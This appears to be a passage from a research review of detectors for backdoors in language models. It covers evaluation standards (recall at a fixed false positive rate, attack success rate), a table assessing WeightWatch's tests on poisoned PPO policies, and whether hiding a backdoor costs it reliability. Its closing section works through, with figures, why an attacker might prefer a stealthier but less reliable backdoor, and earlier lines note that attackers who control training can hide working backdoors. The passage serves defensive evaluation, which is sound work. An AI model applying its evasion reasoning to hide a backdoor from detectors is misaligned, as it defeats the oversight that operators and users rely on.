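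Recall needs to be measured at a fixed false positive rate, such as the 1% that Bailey and colleagues use, because AUROC also counts thresholds that would raise far too many false alarms for a chat service. Setting the threshold takes many clean prompts. With 1,000, a rate of 1% means ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 100, the threshold would depend on a single prompt.

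Testers should also report how often the attack works, because a backdoor that evades detection only because it doesn't work is harmless. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) deals with this by scoring only the triggered prompts that activate the backdoor and the clean prompts that get a normal answer. One of its test models was built to evade detectors that read activations, though it wasn't built through preference training.

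WeightWatch's test on the five PPO policies meets some of these conditions:

| Condition | Does the test meet it? |
|---|---|
| Detector fitted to the finished model | Yes, separately for each policy |
| Triggers unknown to the defender | Yes, but all five are fixed strings |
| Recall at a limited false positive rate | Yes, at least 98.7% at under 2% |
| Realistic attacker budget | Doubtful, since 25% of the data was poisoned |
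| Attacker who plans for the detector | No |

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch is not robust to an adversary who knows about it. The evasion they mention requires altering the finished model's weights, which an annotator could not do, and they believe a defender could notice it. The high recall therefore does not show how WeightWatch would perform against someone who poisoned preference data expecting the detector.

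The SAE detector for Rando and Tramèr's reward model is also inadequate, because it had already been exposed to the trigger and its false positive rate is unpublished.

### Does hiding make a backdoor less reliable?

Defenders can argue that because a backdoor must change what the model does, an attacker who suppresses the internal signs of that change may also weaken the backdoor. When Bailey and colleagues could only poison the data, the backdoors that were harder to detect also worked less reliably, but when they controlled training, they hid a backdoor that still worked. The defenders' argument therefore applies more to annotators and data suppliers than to someone who publishes a finished model.

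*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a detector that uses outputs instead of activations. Developers can speed up text generation by having a smaller model propose words for a language model to accept, and the detector measures how often it accepts them. When attackers trained against this signal, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.920 on a fully effective backdoor, and strongly suppressing the signal made the attack much less successful.

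*Assimilation Matters* (2025), which covers models that process images and text, did not find this trade-off. The adaptive attack still succeeded more than 97.5% of the time, but the detector kept a recall of 97.5%. The detector's developers designed this attack, and an independent attacker might have found a better one.

An attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor if it is harder to detect. Suppose a backdoor works on 95% of triggered prompts and a detector catches 99% of them. If success and detection are independent, about 1% of attempts both work and escape detection. If a hidden version works only half the time but the detector catches just 20% of attempts, that share rises to 40%. An attacker who can keep trying would prefer the hidden version even if the operator blocks users after the first alarm, because it would succeed before any alarm about two times in three, compared with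 about 1% of the time for the other. The loss of reliability matters more to an attacker who wants to influence other people's conversations, because each failure is a missed opportunity. A less precise backdoor may also act on prompts without the trigger, where ordinary testing could reveal it.
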